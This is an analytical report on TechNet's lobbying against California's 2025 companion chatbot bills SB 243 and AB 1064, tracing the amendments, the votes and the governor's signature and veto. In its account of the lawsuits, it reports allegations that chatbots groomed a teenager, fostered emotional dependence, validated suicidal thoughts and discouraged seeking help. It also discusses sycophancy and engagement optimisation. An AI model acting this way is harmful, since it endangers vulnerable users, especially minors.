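# TechNet and California's 2025 companion chatbot bills, SB 243 and AB 1064

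## TechNet, companion chatbots and the two bills

TechNet is an American trade association for technology companies. In 2025 it opposed two California bills on companion chatbots, SB 243 and AB 1064. Companion chatbots are AI systems that converse like a person and can sustain a relationship with a user. Both bills passed the legislature by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which mostly concerns disclosure and what a chatbot must do when a user talks about suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have prohibited making many chatbots available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbots met safety conditions.

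Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, a report for the news site Tech Policy Press, that two other trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, came to favor SB 243 as the milder option. TechNet continued to oppose both bills.

### The association and its members

In *We are the Voice of American Innovation*, TechNet calls itself a "national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives" and says its purpose is to promote American innovation. Its members are businesses rather than individual executives. TechNet's slide deck for New Mexico legislators, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, puts their number at 100 and their combined workforce at five million. TechNet mainly provides them with advocacy: lobbying in Washington and all fifty states, help with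 communications, and direct contact with policymakers.

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which each make a general-purpose chatbot, were all members of TechNet in October 2025, according to Lima-Strong. TechNet itself announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had joined. Its 2025 leadership list included the top legal and public-affairs executives of Google and Amazon, with Zoom's chief operating officer as chair.

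TechNet's position on the chatbot bills is weak evidence of what Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI individually wanted, because a member company can disagree with the group. CalMatters (2025), a news outlet that covers California politics, listed TechNet and OpenAI among the opponents of SB 53, a separate 2025 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and quoted Anthropic among its supporters.

Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, represented the association in Sacramento. When TechNet hired him, it said he had worked for the State Assembly for more than ten years, rising to chief of staff to one of its members, and had then lobbied for California's health insurers.

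### What makes a chatbot a companion

Some chatbots are made for companionship. *Companion chatbots* (2025), a staff analysis of SB 243 by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, gives two examples. Users of Character.AI have made millions of bots, some of which mimic parents, girlfriends or therapists, and Replika grew out of an attempt to recreate a dead friend. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, do many kinds of tasks, and their makers do not sell them as friends.

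General-purpose and companion chatbots both run on large language models, and a teenager can use the same model for homework help and to talk about their troubles without anyone changing its code. The Senate committee's staff quoted an article in *MIT Technology Review* whose writers had reviewed a million ChatGPT logs and ranked sexual role-play as the second most popular use. They also quoted OpenAI, which had noticed during early testing of GPT-4o that some testers wrote to it as if they were forming a bond with it.

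Anyone who wants to regulate companion chatbots therefore has to decide what to test for. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, tried several tests.

Padilla's March 2025 text defined a companion chatbot as a system that gave adaptive, humanlike responses and was "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excluded only bots that did nothing but customer service. On its face, the definition covered ChatGPT, because it depended on what a system could do, whatever its developer had built it for.

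Bauer-Kahan's April text looked to use instead. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the staff summary has a chatbot qualify if its maker intended people to use it for their social needs, or if they foreseeably would. By September she had replaced this with a test of behaviour, which staff said she drew from a New York law. The final text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1064*, covers a generative AI system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all of the following:

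- keeping information from earlier sessions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and encourage more of it;
- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt;
- carrying on a continuing dialogue about the user's personal matters.

It excludes customer-service bots, tools for a company's internal use, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical help.

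Because a system must do all of these things to meet the definition, one version of a model can be covered while another is not. A version that retains nothing from past conversations is outside the definition, but one that retains them and regularly asks how the user feels is probably inside it. The word "solely" also makes it hard to fit a product for homework, recipes and idle conversation under the exclusion for research tools.

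Supporters and opponents agreed that large general-purpose products could qualify as companion chatbots. Assembly staff wrote in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* that the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots that simulate sustained humanlike relationships". The bill's findings state that companion features regularly appear in chatbots whose makers did not intend them to serve social needs. Bauer-Kahan wanted the definition to be this broad, but the industry groups considered its breadth the bill's main flaw.

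### Why lawmakers acted

Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gave the bills urgency. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide, alleges that a chatbot designed to mimic human relationships groomed him and contributed to his death. *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT fostered an emotional dependence in Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who also died by suicide, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help.

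Setzer was using a companion product and Raine a general-purpose one, so a law written only for the first kind would have missed the second case. Setzer's death was known before either bill existed, and his mother, Megan Garcia, testified for SB 243 at several hearings. But Raine's story reached the press in late August 2025, when both bills were near the end of the legislative process. Senator Steve Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about it, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, that she thought the outcry over such cases helped her bill win votes from both parties.

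The number of young users also influenced legislators. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported that by May 2025 nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion and over half used one regularly. The figures come from the group's own research, which it cited while campaigning for AB 1064. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about the safety of their companion products.

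### The two bills

**SB 243**, written by Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, covers users of every age. As signed, it requires anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in California (an "operator") to tell users that it is an AI if they might otherwise think it human. Operators must also keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and report on it to the state. Minors get further protections, including reminders to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, so enforcement does not depend on the Attorney General alone.

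**AB 1064.** Bauer-Kahan's bill, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, concerned only people under 18. Its sponsor, meaning the outside group that promoted it, was Common Sense Media. The first version was much broader and would have created a state board to sort AI products for children into risk classes, on the model of the European Union's AI Act. The version that reached the governor only prohibited operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges.

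Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped that Newsom would sign both, although industry groups and child-safety advocates came to treat the bills as rivals. Padilla told Lima-Strong that there was no reason the two bills could not work "in harmony", and Bauer-Kahan said that everyone deserved some protection and children deserved stronger protection. Padilla voted for AB 1064 in the Senate.

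### From committee to governor

A California bill has to pass the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate. In each house it goes first to policy committees, which consider its substance, and then, if it would cost the state money, to an appropriations committee. Before a hearing, the committee's staff write an analysis that explains the bill, often suggests changes, and lists or quotes supporters and opponents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff advised Padilla to make clear that the outside auditors in his early draft had to be independent. Assembly privacy committee staff recorded TechNet's opposition to AB 1064 as early as April. These analyses contain much of what TechNet and its allies argued in writing.

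Authors and committees can amend a bill at almost any stage. SB 243 was amended five times and AB 1064 six times, the last less than a week before the second house voted. An objection from April may therefore concern a clause that no longer existed in September.

When the second house amends a bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step known as concurrence. For AB 1064, this required only a simple majority (California Legislature, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025). The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature.

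The dates and votes below come from two bill-tracking services, LegiScan's *CA SB243* and FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*.

| Stage | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 30 January 2025, Senate | 20 February 2025, Assembly |
| First committee vote | 8 April, Senate Judiciary, 12–0 | 22 April, Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 10–3 |
| Floor vote, first house | 3 June, Senate, 28–5 | 2 June, Assembly, 59–12 |
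| Last amendments | 4 September | 5 September |
| Floor vote, second house | 10 September, Assembly, 59–1 | 10 September, Senate, 31–6 |
| Concurrence | 11 September, Senate, 33–3 | 11 September, Assembly, 60–8 |
| Delivery to the governor | 22 September | 23 September |
| Governor's decision | 13 October, signed | 13 October, vetoed |
| Afterwards | In force from 1 January 2026 | Veto struck from the Assembly's file, 22 January 2026 |

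LegiScan's history of SB 243 lists the Senate's June vote as 28–5, but its list of roll calls gives 28–4. The table follows the history, which cites the page of the official journal. Three Assembly members (Castillo, Dixon and Sanchez) voted no on AB 1064 in June and yes in September, after the Senate had narrowed the bill.

Accounts of the governor's deadline also differ by a day. Lima-Strong gave it as 12 October, while the California State Association of Counties' *Governor's Deadline to Act on Lingering Legislation Approaches* (2025) and CalMatters' *Which of these 2025 bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law?* (2025) gave Monday 13 October. The later date is right, because legislators stayed in session an extra day, until 13 September, and the governor had a month from the end of the session. The earlier date probably reflects the original calendar. Newsom therefore acted on both bills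 on the last possible day. He seems to have signed SB 243 first, since his message vetoing AB 1064 mentions it as already signed.

The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. AB 1064 had passed with more than that, 60 in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate. But overrides are rare in California, as CalMatters noted, and voting for a bill does not commit a member to overriding the governor's veto of it. Assembly staff prepared an analysis of the veto, and the item stayed on the file until 22 January 2026, when the Assembly struck it without an override vote.

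## TechNet's objections to SB 243 and what became of them

TechNet argued against SB 243 in a letter on behalf of a coalition of trade groups that included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Assembly privacy committee staff reprinted the letter in their analysis for a hearing on 8 July and responded to most of its arguments. A week later, TechNet's lobbyist, Robert Boykin, made the same case to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He said TechNet completely agreed with the bill's intent but had serious concerns about its definitions, according to *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

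The staff replies came from the privacy committee, whose chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had a stake in the issue because her own bill, AB 1064, was then before the Senate. CalMatters' transcript of the SB 243 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows Josh Lowenthal chairing in her place and another member filling her seat. LegiScan lists Lowenthal as a coauthor of SB 243. The committee passed the bill 11–1.

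### The breadth of "companion chatbot"

The July version of SB 243 kept the definition of a companion chatbot from Padilla's March version, which covered any system that could meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The bill exempted only bots used purely for customer service.

TechNet objected that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose chatbots, which it considered much less likely than realistic characters to leave people unsure whether they are talking to a bot. It also called the wording vague, questioning whether a chatbot that helps someone rehearse a job interview would be meeting a social need, and whether a chatbot can "sustain a relationship" simply by drawing on a user's earlier queries. Boykin told the Judiciary Committee that the definition would cover Google Gemini and could cover education software.

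Privacy committee staff answered that they were worried less about confusion than about emotional dependence, which can develop without any deception. They cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to play an inattentive boyfriend. They took the meaning of "social needs" from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who used the term for the need to belong, which people usually meet through friends, partners and family. Staff wrote that a mock-interview tool would not normally replace such a relationship, but that memory of past conversations is what lets a chatbot build rapport.

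The staff were persuasive about general-purpose chatbots, since a woman who writes the prompt herself can become attached to a chatbot even though she knows it is a machine. Their argument about vagueness was weaker. They wrote that a chatbot falls under the bill if its design or use begins to fulfil emotional needs, but the bill used a broader test, which was what a chatbot is *capable* of doing. The bill also doesn't mention Maslow, so a court could read "social needs" differently.

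Padilla wanted SB 243 to cover general-purpose chatbots. In his August letter to colleagues about Adam Raine's death, published by the California State Senate (2025), he wrote that the case made it necessary for the bill to keep applying to models like ChatGPT.

The core definition in the chaptered text, the version filed as law, is the same as in July. The Assembly did add exclusions on 4 September. The law now leaves out:

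- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance;
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to elicit emotional responses.

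ChatGPT and Gemini do not fit any of these exemptions, because the word "only" rules out products with other uses and people use both for much more than productivity or research. TechNet's members gained some product exemptions, but TechNet lost on what it had called its primary issue.

### Testing the mock-interview tool

Whether the signed law covers TechNet's example depends on the product. A tool that reads a job description, asks questions, scores the answers and then deletes the session is probably outside the definition of a companion chatbot. It converses and adapts, and it may have a recruiter's name and voice, but it cannot sustain a relationship across sessions and offers little sense of belonging. Its maker could also try to use the exclusion for productivity tools.

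Suppose the maker then adds memory, so that the tool greets the user by name, asks how last week's rejection felt and offers encouragement. This version is much closer to being a companion chatbot. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that "study buddy" chatbots could qualify if they support students emotionally and maintain an ongoing dialogue, and an interview coach with a memory is fairly similar.

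Asking ChatGPT to play the interviewer does not change whether it meets the definition, which depends on what the system can do, and ChatGPT can do much more than conduct interviews. TechNet therefore identified a real uncertainty for makers of specialised tools, but its question gives little reason to exempt large general-purpose chatbots, the products it mainly wanted excluded.

### Notices that the chatbot is not human

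The July bill required operators to tell every user at the start of every conversation that the chatbot was artificial, and to repeat this at least every three hours. TechNet called the repeated reminders unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots. It added that a 2018 California law, SB 1001, already required bots to disclose their identity.

Privacy committee staff replied that SB 243 was about emotional entanglement as well as deception. That argument justifies the bill's scope better than it justifies the notices. The woman in the *Times* profile would have learned nothing from a reminder that ChatGPT is an AI, although it might have interrupted a long session.

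The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff had a stronger answer on SB 1001. That law applies only when someone uses a bot intending to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and many conversations with a companion chatbot involve neither purpose.

The signed law requires the general notice only where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. For adults, this gave TechNet most of what it had asked for. An adult who opens ChatGPT to draft a letter is unlikely to think a person is replying, so the operator would not have to give the notice. If the operator knows a user is a minor, however, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

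### Annual reports and audits

The July bill required operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they had detected suicidal thoughts among users and how many times a chatbot had raised the subject itself. Operators also had to undergo regular audits by an independent third party and publish a summary of the results.

TechNet argued that reports and audits would add "significant costs" for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. Staff replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help, so it was reasonable to assume they also counted such cases. Staff conceded that audits might cost money but said they would stop companies from "grading their own homework". Neither side estimated the cost.

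The Assembly removed the audits and added no new outside check in their place. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, says that self-reporting replaced them, but the July bill had already required annual reports alongside the audits.

The reporting requirement remained, but its contents changed and its start was delayed to 1 July 2027. Operators will have to state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for preventing chatbot responses about suicide. They will not have to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide first, which was the July bill's most direct measure of chatbot behaviour.

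TechNet's complaint about cost may not explain the new contents of the reports. Judiciary Committee staff had warned that requiring operators to count users' statements about suicide could violate the First Amendment. They cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they defined and moderated controversial speech. Staff added that Padilla was interested in refining the reporting clause for this reason. Counting an operator's own referral messages is less likely to raise that problem than counting what users say. The Assembly also required operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, which TechNet had not sought.

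### Age verification

TechNet wrote that requiring "disclosures to minor users" would force platforms to know for certain which users were minors, and that age verification was costly and intruded on privacy. Staff replied that the bill did not require this, since operators had to warn *all* users that companion chatbots might not be suitable for some minors.

The staff were right about the July text. TechNet's objection fits the bill as Padilla introduced it in January, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which tracks the changes between versions. That version would have required operators to give the warning to minors and their parents or guardians. Padilla extended it to all users on 28 March, more than three months before the July hearing. When Assembly staff reprinted TechNet's arguments in an earlier *Senate Third Reading* (2025) on the July version, they left out the passage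 about age.

In September, the Assembly limited several duties to users the operator "knows" to be minors. The law does not require operators to check users' ages. This meets TechNet's privacy concern, but it also gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are.

### The right to sue

SB 243's private right of action lets anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

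TechNet wanted a single enforcer, such as the Attorney General, instead of private lawsuits. It argued that lawsuits would punish operators for trivial faults, such as a glitch that stopped one of the three-hour notices from appearing. It also said they were prone to abuse and encouraged confidential settlements. Under a regulator, it argued, companies could ask for guidance and learn from earlier judgments.

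Privacy committee staff did not reply to this objection, but Judiciary Committee staff addressed part of it the following week. They explained that an injury in fact is a concrete harm to a particular person that has happened or is about to happen. A user could not sue merely because a notice failed to appear, but could have a claim if a chatbot failed to give a required crisis referral and the user then suffered a mental health episode. Staff expected that actual damages in such cases would almost certainly exceed $1,000.

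If a glitch like the one TechNet described dropped one reminder for each of 10,000 users the operator knew to be minors, and a court counted each missing reminder as one violation, damages of $1,000 per violation would total $10 million. But each minor would have to show an injury that resulted from the missing reminder. If 20 of them could, the operator would owe at least $20,000 plus legal fees, and more if anyone's actual damages exceeded $1,000.

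TechNet therefore overstated the danger from trivial faults. It still had a point about cost, because an operator has to pay lawyers even to show that a plaintiff was not injured. Staff did not answer its argument about guidance from a regulator. Padilla told the Judiciary Committee that California's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but that this harm needed its own remedy. The clause became law unchanged.

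### What else changed in September

The July bill also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. Privacy committee staff gave the example of a chatbot sending an unprompted "I miss you" to a user who has stopped messaging. The Assembly deleted this clause, although TechNet had not objected to it in its letter.

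The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued that the clause restricted speech to adults as well as children, and that nobody had shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify this. EFF also considered the suicide protocol too vague and the warning about minors too broad. In its view, these provisions would fail strict scrutiny, the constitutional test that requires a compelling state interest and a narrowly drawn law. The protocol and the warning stayed in the bill, and EFF remained opposed.

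Some amendments made the bill stricter. The July version would have required operators to have a protocol for responding to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, while the signed law requires one for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, including by referring users in crisis to a hotline. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors or telling those minors to engage in sexual conduct.

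| Provision | July bill | TechNet's July position | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core definition | Capable of meeting social needs | Too broad and vague | Unchanged |
| Exclusions | Customer-service bots | Wanted a narrower scope | More business uses, some game characters and smart speakers added |
| General AI notice | Every user, every conversation | Unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots | Only where a reasonable person would be misled |
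| Three-hour reminder | All users | Unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots | Known minors only |
| Annual reports | Counts of suicidal ideation | Costly, little benefit | Referral counts and protocols, from 1 July 2027 |
| Third-party audits | Regular, with public summary | Costly, little benefit | Removed |
| Age verification | Not required | Feared the bill would require it | Not required; some duties depend on knowing a user is a minor |
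| Right to sue | At least $1,000 per violation | Wanted a single public enforcer | Unchanged |
| Unpredictable rewards | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No objection | Removed |

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, although some sources suggest a later date. Senate floor staff wrote that the amendments would "delay the operative date". *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, gave 1 July 2027 for the whole law. The chaptered text applies that date only to the annual reports. A California bill of this kind otherwise takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert also gives January 2026 for the law and July 2027 for the reports.

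### Supporters withdraw

Three days after the September amendments, Tech Oversight California, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, withdrew its support. Its director, Haworth (2025), in *SB 243*, gave Padilla four reasons:

- weaker protections, including fewer notices, a low bar on sexual content and duties that depended on operators knowing a child's age;
- exemptions for video games and smart speakers;
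- the loss of the audits;
- the wait until 2027 for reports.

The chaptered text supports most of this. Haworth's complaint about games is overstated, since the exemption does not cover a game character that can hold a conversation about subjects other than the game.

Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support, according to letters that Lima-Strong obtained. The pediatricians feared that parents would believe their children were protected when they were not. They wrote that without the audits and other protections, the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture". The Judiciary Committee's staff had listed eight organisations in support in July, but the Senate's list had only three by 10 September.

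Padilla replied that he too would want the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. Before the amendments, SB 243 had easily passed the Senate and had cleared three Assembly committees with one vote against it in each, so the governor's signature was probably a greater worry than the legislature's votes. Padilla worked with Newsom's office on the bill.

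### The trade groups divide

The amendments also divided the bill's opponents. Aodhan Downey of CCIA told Lima-Strong that SB 243 was now more reasonable and tailored than AB 1064. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, still asked Newsom to veto it. The network feared speculative lawsuits that small companies could not easily absorb.

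Boykin said in September that SB 243 "establishes clearer rules" but that TechNet still had "concerns with its approach", which he did not specify. In the September floor analysis, staff reprinted only TechNet's objections to the definition and the right to sue. The text repeats the wording of the letter reprinted in July, including the complaint about three-hour notices, although by then the notices applied only to known minors. Staff may have cut the passages that the amendments had made outdated, so the omissions do not necessarily mean that TechNet had dropped its other objections.

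It is not known whether TechNet asked Newsom to veto SB 243. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reported that Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, believed TechNet planned to do so. TechNet did not answer the newspaper's request for comment, and no copy of a veto request has been found. CCIA confirmed its own veto letter only on AB 1064. By January 2026, TechNet (2026) was arguing against changes to SB 243.

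## TechNet's objections to AB 1064 and the governor's veto

On 19 September 2025, TechNet asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 by co-signing CCIA's letter, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). Aodhan Downey sent it on behalf of five trade groups: CCIA, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, CalBroadband and the Civil Justice Association of California.

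Most of the detailed arguments against AB 1064 come from a coalition led by CCIA. TechNet said little in its own name apart from its advertisements. Boykin told Lima-Strong that the bill "imposes vague and unworkable restrictions", and TechNet put out a short statement after the veto.

### How the bill shrank

The April version of Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have regulated nearly every AI system that children were likely to use. According to Assembly privacy committee staff, a nine-member state board would have had until 2028 to write rules for four levels of risk. Developers would have had to register and label their products, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The prohibited level included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, manipulate a child into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful emotional attachment.

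By 23 May the board, the risk levels, the labels and the audits were gone. The bill now applied to "covered products", which meant those same companion chatbots and AI systems that did any of the following:

- collected children's biometric data, with an exception for confirming identity;
- gave children social scores;
- assessed children's emotions, except in some medical settings;
- scraped images of children's faces without a parent's consent.

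Developers could not make a covered product intended for children, and had to take reasonable steps to keep children away from other covered products. Cost was one reason for the cuts to the bill. Common Sense Media wrote in its fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, that an earlier version would have cost the state millions of dollars and that amendments had reduced this to a few hundred thousand.

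Industry objections influenced the July amendments. The coalition had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers could not check every piece of training data from the internet for children's personal information. The committee's staff wrote that Bauer-Kahan agreed to further changes "in response to these concerns". She removed the clauses on consent to training and limited the scraping clause to images that a developer knew showed a child. But the July text of *Assembly Bill No. 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) still prohibited developers from knowingly or recklessly training covered products on children's information.

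On 29 August the definition of a companion chatbot became narrower. According to Senate floor staff's summary, a system had to maintain a persona that offered companionship or claimed to provide therapy to qualify. ChatGPT might have fallen outside this definition because it does not present itself as a friend or partner by default.

A week later, Bauer-Kahan replaced the definition with the one based on New York's law. Staff said the change was for regulatory uniformity, but Adam Raine's death may also have influenced it. The press had just reported his death, the new findings cited it, and staff wrote that the new definition covered the version of ChatGPT he had used.

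The same amendments, made on 5 September, removed everything unrelated to companion chatbots, along with the training ban and the whistleblower protections. The industry groups had succeeded in getting most of the bill removed, but the remaining text covered general-purpose chatbots more clearly than the August version had.

### What the final bill required

AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the bill's final text in *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025). The bill would have applied to systems that simulated a humanlike relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and ongoing conversation about personal matters. It exempted systems that served solely practical purposes, such as customer service, research or technical assistance.

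An operator could offer a companion chatbot to a Californian under 18 only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
2. offering mental health therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult;
3. encouraging the child to harm others or take part in illegal activity;
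4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
5. putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimising engagement in a way that overrode these safeguards.

Until the end of 2026, the duty would have applied only where the operator actually knew that a user was a child. From 1 January 2027, it would have applied to any user under 18 unless the operator had reasonably determined that the user was not a child. Bauer-Kahan took this rule from SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds.

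AB 1064 would have let the Attorney General seek $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages and legal fees. The bill did not specify how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each child with access, a chatbot with 1,000 users under 18 could have cost its operator $25 million.

### The veto request

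The coalition mainly objected that the definition might cover "effectively all chatbots". It argued that nearly every chatbot retains some context and will discuss personal matters if a user raises them. The remaining criterion was that the chatbot ask "emotion-based" questions, a term the bill did not define. The coalition suggested that a chatbot asking whether a user needed anything might qualify, since a desire can be an emotion. It also gave the example of a chatbot that prompts children to write about their feelings in a journal.

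The journal example is good because a chatbot could be useful in this way and still meet the definition. The example of a chatbot asking "Do you need anything else?" is much less convincing, because a court would have to treat that offer of help as an emotional question and then find that the chatbot used it to simulate a humanlike relationship. The coalition read each condition separately and as broadly as possible, but a system had to meet all of them to qualify.

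Parts of the letter do not fit the bill that Newsom received. The opening sentences match those of the letter that Senate Judiciary Committee staff had reprinted in July, and several later passages concern wording that Bauer-Kahan had since removed from the bill.

| Passage in the veto request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Refers to a "developer", defined to include deployers | Applied to operators and had no definition of "developer" |
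| Objects to covering products "intended to be used" by or on a child | Did not contain the phrase |
| Warns that a tech-support chatbot could be covered | Excluded chatbots solely for customer service or technical assistance |
| Objects to liability because a child's use is foreseeable | Asked whether harmful conduct was foreseeable, and had a separate rule on knowing a user's age |

The coalition had updated other parts, including its discussion of the three conditions in the definition. The outdated passages weaken its complaint about scope but not its arguments about older teenagers, free speech or lawsuits.

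**Older teenagers and free speech.** The bill applied the same rules to 17-year-olds as to seven-year-olds. The coalition argued that minors have First Amendment rights, which grow stronger with age, and cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. *Brown* is a serious obstacle to any law that keeps minors from a broad range of speech. But it doesn't settle whether AB 1064 was constitutional, because the bill targeted how a product treats a particular child, including in sexual exchanges. A lower age limit could also have excluded teenagers like Raine, who was 16.

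The coalition warned that developers would withhold chatbots from California unless they used intrusive age checks. This was wrong for 2026, because an operator that did not know a user was a child would have had no duty under the bill. The concern was reasonable from 2027 onwards, when operators would have needed some basis for deciding who was an adult. The bill did not say what would count as a reasonable determination. An operator could have avoided determining users' ages by making its chatbot safe enough for everyone, or by leaving out one of the features in the bill's definition of a companion chatbot.

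The coalition objected to private lawsuits under AB 1064 because it expected lawyers to interpret the bill's vague terms broadly and thought the risk of litigation would discourage innovation. The bill's requirement of actual harm would have excluded claims over trivial faults. But the bill also allowed punitive damages, which SB 243 does not mention, and these would have made losing the remaining suits more expensive.

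### The estimated cost to California

The coalition also told Newsom that AB 1064 could cost the state billions. It took forecasts that AI would raise economic output by 1% to 15% and applied them to California's tax revenue of about $266 billion, which gives a loss of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year by the end of the decade. This estimate assumes that California misses the main economic gains from AI altogether because the bill bans most practical AI tools or restricts them to a small group of users. That scenario has little to do with AB 1064, which restricted companion chatbots for minors.

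The lower estimate is based on AI companies moving 2,000 jobs out of state. With each job paying $200,000 and an effective tax rate of 7.25%, California would lose $29 million a year in income tax. Lost capital gains tax of up to $15 million would bring the total to up to $44 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the coalition gave no evidence that 2,000 jobs would leave. The calculation assumes that each departing job costs the state $22,000, so 200 departures would cost $4.4 million. The coalition's $440 million figure assumes 20,000 departures. The coalition also called $44 million a "floor", although that number includes its highest estimate of the capital gains tax the state might lose.

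Moving jobs out of California would not have helped a company escape the bill either, because the duty would have applied to anyone who offered a companion chatbot to a child living in the state. A company might still leave because it disliked California's regulation in general, but that is a much weaker reason to expect thousands of departures.

The official estimate was far smaller, with the Department of Justice expecting to spend about $500,000 or less on enforcement, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the veto. Court costs were unknown and potentially significant.

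### Could a general-purpose chatbot comply?

Assembly staff agreed with the coalition that the bill's definition covered general-purpose chatbots that simulate a relationship. They disagreed about whether such chatbots could meet the safety conditions or whether the bill amounted to a ban.

In a statement quoted in the same analysis, the coalition said it was unclear how a general-purpose model could comply without excluding everyone under 18. It argued that context determines whether a reply encourages disordered eating or favours a user's beliefs over the facts. Its examples included a chatbot giving ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager who had not mentioned an eating disorder, a seven-year-old asking whether Santa is real, and a child asking whether a sick parent will die.

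These examples are weaker than the general argument. Ordinary dietary advice does not obviously encourage an eating disorder, and a chatbot can answer a frightened child gently without endorsing a false belief. The Santa example does fit the bill's wording. Staff described the fifth behaviour as "excessive sycophancy", but the bill did not require the validation to be excessive. A child told that Santa exists would struggle to show actual harm, although the Attorney General would not have needed to show any.

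The coalition's objection to the standard itself was stronger. The standard was based on what a chatbot was foreseeably *capable* of doing, so good safeguards might not have been enough if an operator could foresee them failing. Language models do not always respond in the same way, and users look for ways around the models' restrictions. AB 1064's own findings said that safeguards become less effective in long conversations and that industry statements had confirmed this, so an operator would have found it hard to call such a failure unforeseeable. The bill also had no defence for an operator that had taken reasonable precautions.

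A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, to cover only failures that a careful operator would anticipate and prevent. But operators could not have counted on that, so many would probably have kept their companion features away from minors.

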